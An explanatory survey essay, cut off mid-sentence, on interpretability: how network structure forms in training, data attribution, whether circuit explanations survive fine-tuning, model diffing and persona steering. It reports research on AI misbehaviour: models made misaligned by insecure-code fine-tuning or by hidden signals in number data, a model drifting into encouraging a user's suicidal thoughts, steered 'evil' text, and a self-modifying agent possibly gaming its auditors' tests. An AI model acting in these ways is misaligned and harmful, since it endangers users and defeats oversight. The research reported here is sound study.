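Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training, which laws about the loss don't describe. It treats training as a series of sudden transitions from one kind of structure to another. It draws on singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which deals with models where many different settings of the weights compute the same function. In the two-weight network, for instance, every pair with a × b = 3 is equally good, so the best settings form a curve instead of a single point. The theory relates what a network learns to the shape of regions like this.

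The induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence, is a well-studied example of a circuit that can form suddenly. If a text contains "Dr Okafor" and the model later reaches "Dr" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Dr" and copies what came after it. The induction head depends on another head that tracks which word came before each word. The Pythia models' sudden ability to continue a list of numbers depended on heads much like these.

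The two-weight network suggests a reason for the jump. Each head is useless without the other, so training does little to improve either until both have begun to work. A real attention circuit is much more complicated than two numbers multiplied together, so this explanation is only plausible. But the two-weight network shows how an unchanging training rule can produce a sudden change without a sudden cause.

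A network's training history may also explain structures that have no use. Simon and colleagues take up Naomi Saphra's 2022 comparison between training and evolution. Biologists often say that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and a network's internal structure may likewise make most sense in the light of its training. A giraffe's laryngeal nerve runs from its brain down to its chest and back up to its throat. No engineer would choose that route, but the nerve follows it because the giraffe inherited the route from fishlike ancestors, in which it was short.

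When the two-weight network is trained in very small steps, a² − b² keeps its starting value, because a² and b² always change at the same rate. If a starts at 0.5 and b at 0.3, that value is 0.16. Training the network to multiply by 3 brings a to about 1.755 and b to about 1.709, and a² − b² is still 0.16. If the weights had started equal, both would have ended at about 1.732. The two networks give the same answers, so the inequality of the weights doesn't affect the output, and only the starting point explains it. Larger networks have similar conserved quantities, although training with bigger steps and random batches slowly erodes them.

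This partly supports Hillis's doubt that every line of an evolved program has a purpose, but a part without a purpose can still have a causal explanation. Researchers can also test whether a structure in a network is a leftover by intervening both during and after training. If removing the structure from the finished network changes nothing, it may never have mattered, or it may have helped something else form and then become idle. To find out which, researchers can train the network again while preventing the structure from forming. If the new network performs worse, the structure was needed during training.

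### Changing the training data

Researchers can also intervene on a network's training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, which has weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The models then produced harmful responses in conversations unrelated to programming, including, in some cases, claims that humans should be enslaved. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

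When a model becomes misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, the cause could be fine-tuning of any kind, learning to write code, or learning to write flawed code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the controls that separate these explanations. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, which counts against the first two. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also did not become misaligned when the examples presented the code as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the apparent reason for writing it seems to have mattered.

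These experiments find a cause by changing one feature of the training data, without any knowledge of what happens inside the model. They do not explain how the change spreads from code to the model's other behavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes this spread to narrow fine-tuning wearing away the model's earlier safety training. Any explanation of this kind also has to show why fine-tuning on secure code does not have the same effect.

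*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a later experiment in which the cause is much harder to see. The researchers made a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code. They had this model write sequences of numbers, then removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

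Someone who read the training data would find only lists of harmless numbers. She could discover the cause only by tracing where the numbers came from, or by training a second model on numbers from a different teacher and comparing the two models. A person with access to the data may therefore not recognise what in it matters, much as access to the weights did not make them readable.

### Tracing an answer back to its examples

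Training-data attribution addresses the narrower causal question of how a model's output would have differed without a given training example. The most direct way to answer it is to remove the example and retrain the model.

Suppose a network has a single weight, every input is 1, and the right outputs in its three training examples are 2, 4 and 9. The weight that minimises the squared error is the average of those outputs, 5. Without the third example, the weight would be 3, so including it raised the weight by 2.

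Nobody can retrain a language model once for each of billions of examples, so researchers use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an example. With a loss of half the squared error, the third example's slope at the trained weight is 5 − 9 = −4, and the total curvature is 3, or 1 for each example. Removing the example should therefore change the weight by about −4/3, to 3.67. This estimated change is in the right direction but a third too small, because it uses the curvature from before the example was removed. With a thousand similar examples, the error would be negligible.

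For a large network, the greater worry is that slope and curvature describe only the area close to its trained weights. Some attribution methods replace the network with a linearised version, a straight-line approximation around those weights. This should work better for fine-tuning, which seems to change language models in a nearly linear way, than for the whole of training. Meterez and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their linearised models became inaccurate almost immediately early in training. An estimate of a page's influence on the model is therefore less reliable if the page appeared in the first hours of training than if it appeared in the last.

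Researchers can check the estimates by retraining a model without some of its data and comparing the result with the prediction. But even a perfect estimate would measure only the effect of removing one example. If a thousand pages state that Austin is the capital of Texas, removing any one of them probably changes nothing. Each page then gets a score near zero, even though together the pages are the reason the model can name the capital. As with backup genes, the solution is to remove them in groups.

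### Averages and meanings

Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to describe everything about a network. They write that a map as detailed as the world would be useless, so the theory should give up detail for insight. It therefore mostly describes averages over many weights and examples.

Average loss can obscure rare behavior that some people need to know about. Suppose a model behaves normally except on one prompt in 10,000, where its loss is higher by 5. Its average loss rises by only 0.0005, which no one would notice on a training curve. Even a law that predicted the average perfectly would be little help to an auditor looking for a hidden mechanism.

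The theory also explains little about meaning. Its variables are quantities like sharpness and loss, but a person who asks why a model answered "Austin" wants an explanation that mentions Texas. Simon and colleagues accept this, and point out that nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They hope learning mechanics will give interpretability a firmer basis, for example by showing when a network actually stores its concepts as directions.

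Sceptics object that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one, and that the systems theorists can solve are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting behaviour to explain is recent, and that theories of small pieces are already useful, such as the rule for choosing step sizes. The reply is fair, but it does not show that these theories will combine into a general one. Their title is a prediction, and the five kinds of evidence support it better for the speed and stability of training than for what a network learns.

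## Whether an explanation survives changes to the system

The argument's fifth premise is that any explanation of a system stops applying when the system changes. A theory of training would explain how a network's weights change, but researchers also need to know whether their explanation of yesterday's model still applies today. That probably depends on the change. An explanation of a car's engine still applies after an oil change, but not after the engine is replaced with an electric motor.

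### Counting the predictions that still hold

On the interventionist account, an explanation of a network implies what would happen if someone changed certain things inside it. We can therefore test whether it survives an update:

1. List some interventions and the result that the explanation predicts for each, and check that the predictions are right.
2. Update the system.
3. Repeat the interventions and count how many predictions still hold.

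In an invented example, a bank's language model is meant to discuss an account only after the customer has proved who she is. Researchers explain this behavior by a feature that becomes active once she has passed the check. They derive 20 predictions from this explanation. For ten kinds of request, switching the feature off should make the model refuse. For six, switching it on should make the model answer a customer who has not passed. Switching off any of four unrelated attention heads should change nothing. After the bank fine-tunes the model on questions about mortgages, 17 of the 20 predictions still hold.

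Whether the three failures matter depends on what they are. If the researchers predicted that the model would refuse at least 90% of the time, and in three cases it now refuses 88% of the time, that does little damage to the explanation. If the model now refuses three kinds of request even with the feature on, the explanation needs an extra condition, and some customers will be annoyed. But if the model now answers three kinds of request with the feature off, it has a second way to reach the account details, and the bank was relying on the explanation to rule that out.

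Some of the successes may also be weak evidence for the explanation, because the four predictions about unrelated heads would hold under almost any explanation. If all the failures were among the other predictions, 13 out of 16 is a fairer score.

### More of the same training

The mildest kind of update is further training on the same data. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights over 300 billion tokens of training. One task used sentences like the one about the mango, which the finished models complete in three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and a third group makes the other name more likely, mostly by copying it.

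The heads doing these jobs changed during training, but the three steps stayed the same. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, and others took its place. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect ran through each step at many points in training. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no dramatic shifts once the circuit had formed.

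The explanation "some heads copy the name that appears once" would have stayed true after the change, unlike one that named the particular copying head. But it is less informative, so an engineer who wanted to switch off the copying would have to find the heads again, though she would know what to look for.

This evidence comes from one simple task and one family of models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives some reason for caution about longer training. In the language model OLMo-2-1B, different inputs shared components most within the first 32 billion tokens, and this sharing declined over the rest of the run. An explanation tested on a few prompts early in training might therefore cover fewer prompts later. Reuse also depended on the level of description. In finished models, the median reuse score across inputs was 88.6% for circuits made of large components such as attention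 heads, and 3.9% for circuits made of single neurons.

### Fine-tuning for a task

Fine-tuning changes a model more deliberately. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) came close to running the survival test. They gave LLaMA-7B a list of seven boxes with an object in each, and asked what was in one of them. They found 72 attention heads that did the task as well as the whole model when they replaced each remaining head's output with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

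| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights free to change | 82% | 72% |

Randomly chosen sets of heads scored about zero. In Goat-7B, the old circuit did better than the whole original model, so fine-tuning had improved the existing parts. When Prakash and colleagues copied activity from the fine-tuned circuits into LLaMA-7B, its performance improved too, which suggests that the models store the information in related ways.

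But the old circuit of 72 heads accounts for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat-7B gained. The two arithmetic models' own circuits had 175 heads, including nearly all the old ones. The old heads still track the boxes after fine-tuning, but they no longer do all the tracking, which would matter more to an auditor.

LLaMA-7B could already track the boxes fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, instead chose mathematical tasks that the original models did badly on, such as finding least common multiples. They extracted circuits from a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights at successive points during fine-tuning. Most of the components in the circuits stayed, but the connections between them changed two to three times as fast as the components did. The changes became smaller as fine-tuning went on.

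They contrast this with the 2024 result, and it does suggest that teaching a model something new disturbs its mechanisms more than improving what it can already do. But part of the difference between components and connections may come from the method, which selects the most important 5% of connections. A component with many connections can lose several and still be in the circuit.

Later studies look at features instead of heads. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of the features in the layer studied. If that is typical, explanations that don't involve those features have a good chance of surviving.

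Researchers need a fixed reference to measure such shifts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders trained on the original Gemma 3 1B and keeps them frozen while the model learns four tasks. *From Weights to Features* (2026) does the same for a model that learns tasks in sequence. Because the autoencoders stay the same, any change in their output must come from the model. But their features describe the original model, so a new feature can show up only as an error or as an odd mixture of old ones.

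Looking for the part itself can also mislead. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers changed a model's behaviour by editing its weights, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary data not chosen to oppose the edit. Fine-tuning could undo much of the change in behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact. Someone who inspected the weights might wrongly conclude that the edit still had its old effect. The same could happen to the readable edits that an agent makes to itself, so researchers would have to repeat the intervention after any further training.

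### What chat tuning changes

Turning a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model is a larger change. Model diffing studies such changes by comparing the two models directly, which should be easier than explaining either from scratch if they share most of their mechanisms.

One tool for this is the crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on both models at once. It learns a single list of features, each with one direction for the base model and another for the chat model. The length of each direction shows how much that model uses the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this score:

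½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / larger length).

If both lengths are 2, the score is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the base length is 1, the score is 0.75. If the base length is 0, the score is 1, and the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

A standard crosscoder comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most were not. The standard training method penalises the length of the vectors that represent a feature in each model, so when the base model used a feature only weakly, the penalty could shrink its vector for that model to zero. The crosscoder also sometimes listed a shared feature twice, once for each model. Minder and colleagues identified these errors by calculating how much of each supposed chat-only feature would best fit the base model's activity. For a real chat-only feature, that amount should be close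 to zero.

Removing the penalty and limiting how many features could be active at a time largely fixed the problem. Many of the remaining chat-only features were easy to understand. One responded when a user stated something false. Another responded to questions about the model's own experiences, and its activity was 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?"

They also tested the features by running the base model up to its middle layer, adding the chat model's version of some features, and letting the chat model's later layers finish the computation. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-scoring features closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions near the start of a reply, while adding the other half closed only 6%. Adding every feature in the crosscoder closed 78% of the gap there, but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies,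 adding the activity that the crosscoder failed to reproduce closed slightly more of the gap than adding all its features did, so the features leave out a lot of what chat tuning changed.

Minder and colleagues also left open whether chat tuning creates new features, because they could not tell a new feature from an old one that had begun to respond to different text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model and shares the rest between them. This makes differences easier to find, but a feature reserved for one model may still have a counterpart in the other, so researchers would need the same checks.

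Matching features with similar directions and assuming they still have the same effects would be simpler than the survival test, but results from an unchanged model suggest that it can't replace the test. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found that similarity in direction is a poor guide to which features affect each other, even between neighbouring layers. In Pythia-160M, they found 38,125 cases where removing a feature strongly affected another feature downstream. In 88% of them, the downstream feature was not close in direction to either of the earlier features that predicted it. They leave comparisons across updates to future work.

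### Features that vanish and features that go unread

A network that learns one task after another often loses the ability to do the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An explanation of how it did the first task then fails, either because the relevant feature is gone or because the feature remains but later layers no longer use it correctly.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, separate these with what they call the feature-reader model. It gives each feature a readout, a later part of the network that recovers the feature's value. Suppose the feature "yellow" has the direction (1, 0) in a layer of two neurons, and the readout takes the value of the first neuron. An input with a yellow value of 3 produces the activity (3, 0), and the readout gets 3. Training on a second task could then have these effects:

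- If the direction turns to (0, 1), the activity is (0, 3). The old readout gets 0, but a new one that uses the second neuron gets 3.
- If the direction shrinks to (0, 0), the activity is (0, 0) and no readout can recover the 3.

There are intermediate cases, because a layer often holds more features than it has neurons, so some must overlap. Masip and colleagues measure how far a feature has its direction to itself by its capacity,

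capacity = (φ · φ)² / Σ (φ · φⱼ)²,

where φ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all the features in the layer, including itself. Suppose the layer also holds features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The capacity of "yellow" is 1 / (1 + 0.36 + 0), or about 0.74. If "yellow" fades to half its length while the others stay the same, its capacity falls to 0.41, and a readout that amplifies it will amplify interference from the others too.

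In this model, a feature that the new task never uses stays as it was, unless the training method gradually shrinks unused weights. The most dangerous case is a new task that uses the same features towards different answers. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) found in another artificial setting that weak features with a lot of overlap were the easiest to forget, while strong features could withstand the overlap. These results suggest that explanations are likely to expire first when they rely on weak, overlapping features or on features that a new task uses differently.

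Masip and colleagues then studied an image network that learned to classify ten kinds of picture, two kinds at a time. They used a crosscoder to follow its features through all five tasks. To test whether the network had just stopped reading the old features, they built new readouts from the features' current directions. If the features were intact, the new readouts should have restored the lost accuracy. They did for the first task but only marginally for the others, so fading of the features seems to have caused most of the forgetting. The readouts could also have failed because the crosscoder missed some of the features that mattered, and Masip and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

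Researchers' instruments can go out of date, just as a network's readouts can. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one version of a language model can lose accuracy after the model is updated. A probe refitted at sampled steps of reinforcement learning showed no detectable trend in accuracy. In the survival test, researchers should therefore try to find a feature again before counting predictions based on it as failures.

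### Recognising a shared explanation before finding it

Repeating every intervention after each update would take a lot of work, and for most of what a model does, nobody has an explanation to test. It would help to be able to tell whether two networks work the same way without first knowing how they work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a method for this.

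They assume that changing parts of a network that have no effect on a task leaves the explanation of how it does the task unchanged. This lets them make many variants of a network that share its explanation, without knowing what that explanation is. They make variants of two networks and compare the variants' internal activity, ignoring differences that a linear map can remove. If the two networks work differently, two variants of the first should usually be more alike than a variant of the first and a variant of the second. If they work the same way, neither pair should be consistently more alike.

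The score is 1 when variants of the same network are closer in half of the comparisons, and 0 when they are closer in all of them. For example, if they are closer in 11 of 20 comparisons, the score is 0.9.

To check the score, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose explanations they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would barely have distinguished the algorithms. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

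They also applied the method to language models completing sentences with the right name. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

Researchers could make the same comparison between a model before and after an update, although Sun and Toneva compared only separate models. A high score would be a reason to keep the old explanation, and a low score would be a reason to re-examine it. Researchers would still need experiments, because before making the comparison they must find out which parts of the model they can alter without affecting the task. The score also doesn't measure whether the old explanation was right.

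### A network that experiments on itself

A system that changes often might keep an explanation of itself up to date. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) studies a simple version of this, called self-interventional learning. The system disables or replaces some of its own parts, records how its performance changes, and trains a model of itself on the results. This self-model then has to predict the effects of interventions the system has not tried.

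The test system was artificial, so Tomaszewski knew what its parts did, but the learner was not given this information. In 30 runs with different random seeds, the system first tested its parts singly and then in pairs. As the number of pairs rose from 4 to 56, the average error of its predictions for untried interventions fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. In a separate control, Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that the results no longer matched the interventions that had caused them. The average error was 0.0740 with the shuffled records and 0.0138 with the correct ones, so the self-model had learned something about which parts did what.

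It learned to recognise backups, but did not reliably recognise synergy, where two parts have a large effect only together. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because a hidden mechanism might need two parts that each look harmless on their own.

Using the self-model to choose changes worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than remembering the results of earlier experiments. In a test on a standard image network, it also gave no advantage over trying repairs directly. The self-model is better evidence that a system can learn to predict the effects of changes to itself than that it needs such predictions to improve.

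A self-model also needs outside checks. If the system chooses which interventions to try, it can miss the same kind of mechanism every time while its predictions still agree with its records. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports a related failure in systems that learned from evidence they had generated themselves. Their accuracy on outside tests hardly improved, although they remained perfectly consistent with the evidence they accepted. Final accuracy was 0.45 and 0.46 higher in the two versions with independent verification. Those versions were also perfectly consistent, so consistency could not show which systems were improving.

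Language models' accounts of themselves can also be wrong, as with the account of how a model added 36 and 59. After each update, people could check a self-model by choosing new interventions, recording its predictions, and then carrying out the interventions on a copy of the system.

### Repeated self-modification

No published study appears to have tracked an explanation of an AI system while the system repeatedly and autonomously modified itself. Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. The exceptions are mostly studies of training or fine-tuning that people control. The household agent study comes closest, but the agent kept only one edit, and the study did not test whether an earlier explanation of its behaviour still held.

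Researchers could run such a study on that kind of agent by explaining one of its behaviours, writing down their predictions, and repeating the interventions after every edit the agent kept. They would also need to hide some predictions from the agent, in case it chose edits that happened to preserve only the results it was measuring.

We can't predict how this would turn out from the results for single updates, because small losses add up. If each edit broke 15% of the predictions that still held, as in the bank's case, 44% of the original predictions would remain after five edits and 20% after ten. Researchers who corrected the explanation after each edit would need to repair only the latest 15%, as long as they could work faster than the agent changed.

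## Purposes, psychology and prediction as other ways of understanding

The argument ends with the claim that people need another way to understand machines that learn and change themselves. Hillis and Ito offered farming and skiing as models, but philosophers and AI researchers have made more specific proposals. Some would explain a system by its goals, its beliefs or its outward behaviour. Others would study large patterns in a network instead of small parts, treat the network as a mathematical object, or settle for reliable predictions.

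On Woodward's account of explanation, any of these proposals is a causal explanation if it lets us work out what would have happened had something been different, and if someone could in principle make that change. It can still leave out most of the detail, as when a doctor blames a faint on low blood pressure without describing the blood cells.

### Goals

Suppose a neural network is playing Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road, and it moves the frog left as a truck approaches. "It moved left to avoid the truck" explains the move by a goal, without mentioning the network's weights. Kästner and Crook defend a closely related kind of explanation. They think that making AI safe requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole, so researchers should study how its functions fit together, as life scientists do with organisms.

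Explaining the frog's move left by its goal of arriving safely implies predictions about what it would do in other traffic. Without the truck, it should keep going straight. With the truck on its left, it should go right. If it does, some present state of the network responds to trucks and produces the move. That state is an ordinary cause, whereas the safe arrival comes too late to cause the move. If the frog goes left whatever the traffic, the explanation was wrong. Kenton and colleagues identified their mouse's goal in much the same way.

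An explanation by goals can also remain true after an update replaces many of the parts involved, as long as the network still dodges trucks. But it leaves out how the network detects trucks, so we can't use it to predict that the frog might ignore one in an unfamiliar colour.

### Beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can often predict a system best by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives his example of a chess program. It is more practical to predict the program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by following its electronics. This doesn't require deciding whether it really wants anything.

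*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the same approach but warns that it can be much harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. Context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If a user writes that it is 1450 and asks for help planning a voyage, the reply may leave out America, and it would be hard to say what the model believed about America.

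In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well the stance works. They gave language models 500 cases of each of three problems: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. They asked 16 differently worded questions about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They inferred one number from the answers to some of the questions, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

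Suppose the estimated probability that one Werewolf player is the werewolf is 30%. A bet that wins 4 points if she is the werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, so the model should accept it. If the win were only 2 points, the bet would be worth −0.1 points on average, so the model should refuse it.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the most capable models, they stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder tested them on a problem or style of question not used to fit the formula. Results were much worse for weaker models.

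A single number can encode any behaviour if researchers may decode it however they like. Powerful maps cause the same problem for causal abstraction. To avoid it, Smolin and Wilder allowed only simple formulas in which a stronger belief always makes the matching action more likely. With that restriction, we can use the belief to predict how the model's decision would change if someone changed the odds. An explanation based on the belief therefore passes the test, though it gives much less detail than a list of active features.

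### Behaviour

Before biologists could look inside a living brain, they learned a great deal about animals by changing an animal's surroundings and watching what it did. Researchers can study machines the same way. Smolin and Wilder defend this approach as a counterpart to interpretability because it specifies exactly which behaviour interpretability researchers should try to locate inside the model.

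For example, their experiments posed the same decision as a probability above which to act, as penalties for two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. The payoffs were identical, but weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. The strongest model tested this way, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed hardly any such effect. Changing the wording while keeping the payoffs fixed is an intervention, so presenting the decision as a bet was one cause of the weaker models' caution.

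Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, describes the better-known case of facial recognition systems that were far less accurate for people with darker skin, which anyone could discover by testing them from outside. The training images were mostly of people with light skin, and the gap shrank considerably when developers corrected the imbalance. This explanation identifies a cause and a remedy without describing the systems' internal workings.

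How much detail a behavioural explanation needs depends on which alternative the person asking has in mind. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives the example of asking why Adam ate the apple, which could mean why Adam and not someone else, or why the apple and not the pie. Similarly, a customer whose bank's model refuses her a loan may want to know which small change to her application would have got it approved. Trying different entries is enough to find out. A regulator who asks why this year's model refuses more people than last year's will probably need to know how the bank trained both.

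### Large patterns instead of small parts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should look inside networks but start at a higher level than neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule in the air. They point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can work with is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If so short a text could capture what the model does, the model would not have needed to be so large. A summary would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

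They support this with the field's past results. One popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same results after researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A pattern that seemed to explain one neuron in BERT vanished when researchers tried different sentences. A team at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did a single task, and its explanation worked less well when the format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful requests.

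The record is a good reason to distrust claims to have explained a whole model, but the argument about size doesn't rule out explanations of single behaviours. "The battery is flat" explains why a car won't start without describing the rest of the car. In the same way, an explanation of one behaviour can be short even if a full account of the model can't. He and colleagues certified many narrow claims of this kind.

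The dispute reflects two different expectations about what training produces. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* holds that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that this kind of optimism only assumes that models work in steps that people can follow. The model that linked Dallas to Austin through Texas took at least one such step, so the optimists are sometimes right, but how often is an open question.

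Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them to change a model's behavior.

### Steering a model's character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the character that chat models adopt by default, a helpful AI assistant. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each role. They averaged the activity in a middle layer over the responses that fitted the role. They then subtracted the average across the roles from the average for the default character to get a single direction. For example, if a layer with two neurons averaged (5, 2) in the default character and (1, 2) across the roles, the direction would be (4, 0).

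Lu and colleagues steered a model by adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction while it wrote. For example, subtracting half of (4, 0) from an activity of (5, 2) gives (3, 2). An unsteered model told to be a lawyer will typically say that it is a language model that can give legal advice. Models steered slightly away from the default were more likely to take on such a role completely. With stronger steering, they often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

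A model's activity can also move along this direction without any steering. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its default character and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity along this direction within the normal range reduced the harm. The drift therefore helps to explain the harmful reply, because preventing the drift changed what the model wrote.

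Steering can change a model's tone drastically. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives examples in which researchers strengthened a direction for evil. Given a sentence about a person who discovers a flaw in a system, the steered model continued with his longing to wreak havoc on the world. The judge scored this text 90.1 out of 100 for evil and 87.9 for coherence. Another sample scored 94.8 and 88.7. The paper presents both as high-scoring examples, so they show what steering can do and not its average effect. The household agent's edit is more useful for judging an average effect, because strengthening one direction modestly reduced the agent's wasted steps over many runs.

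These explanations are deliberately coarse. The patterns that distinguish one role from another accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in the three models' activity during ordinary conversations. The explanations also have a limited range. The method for preventing drift sets a floor on activity along the direction, at the level that a quarter of the researchers' calibration samples fell below. If the floor is 2, the method raises an activity of 1.2 to 2 and leaves an activity of 3 unchanged. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors set in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activity in some language lies below the English floor, the method will alter it even when nothing is wrong.

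Steering is an intervention, just like swapping the activity of one attention head, so the top-down approach is a way of finding causes, not a replacement for causal explanation. Jack Lindsey worked on both this study and the one that traced the route through Texas, so researchers evidently don't have to choose between the two levels.

### Prediction without understanding

A more radical proposal is to accept that we can predict things we will never understand. David Weinberger makes this case in an essay for Aeon, which Berkman Klein Center's *Learn from machine learning* (2021) introduces. He imagines DeepMetab, a system that predicts how the human body will react to almost anything. It might find that a pattern of veins in the eye signals arthritis, but only in combination with 50 other factors, which vary with one another. Weinberger concludes that "the world is the real black box", and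 he thinks such systems succeed because they don't need rules simple enough for people to understand.

He doesn't deny that there are laws. His example is a falling coin, whose exact path depends on every passing pigeon as well as on gravity. We can still use the law to estimate how long the fall will take, which is what we are most likely to ask. Ignoring the air, a coin takes two seconds to fall 20 metres and four seconds to fall 80. Pigeons may change these times slightly, but the time still depends on the height.

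Weinberger expects people to use DeepMetab to ask "What if?", but prediction can mislead them here. Suppose that 8% of people who take a cholesterol drug have a heart attack within ten years, compared with 3% of people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to patients who are already at risk. A system trained on their records would correctly predict a higher risk for a patient on the drug. If she stopped taking it in the hope of reducing her risk to 3%, she would be mistaking a sign of her risk for its cause. To predict what would happen if she stopped, the system would need data from trials or some knowledge of why doctors prescribe the drug.

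Prediction alone therefore fails the test as an explanation of the body. It can still be used when nobody plans to intervene, as in forecasting tomorrow's weather. According to the Santa Fe Institute, its president, David Krakauer, similarly sees a growing split between the tools that predict best and the ones we can understand.

### Having an explanation and understanding it

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks whether forecasters who use deep learning understand the weather. In 2021, Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to predict four variables across the globe, using almost no scientific knowledge of the weather. The networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. According to Beisbart, to understand why something happened, a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it for good reasons, and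 be able to reason with it. Someone who only reads the networks' forecast usually doesn't know whether the networks contain an explanation, but she may still use them as one source of evidence in a longer investigation.

The philosopher Alison Hills lists the abilities this kind of reasoning requires. For the question about Dallas, they include putting the explanation in one's own words, inferring that replacing Texas with California would change the answer to "Sacramento", and working back from "Sacramento" to a different state as the intermediate step. A student who memorised the sentence "it identified Texas first" but had none of these abilities would have an explanation without understanding it.

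The distinction matters in a dispute over whether philosophers' accounts of explanation apply to neural networks at all. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, say that they do. Their example is a network with 18 layers that classifies mammograms by how dense the breast tissue is. They apply four standard accounts to it:

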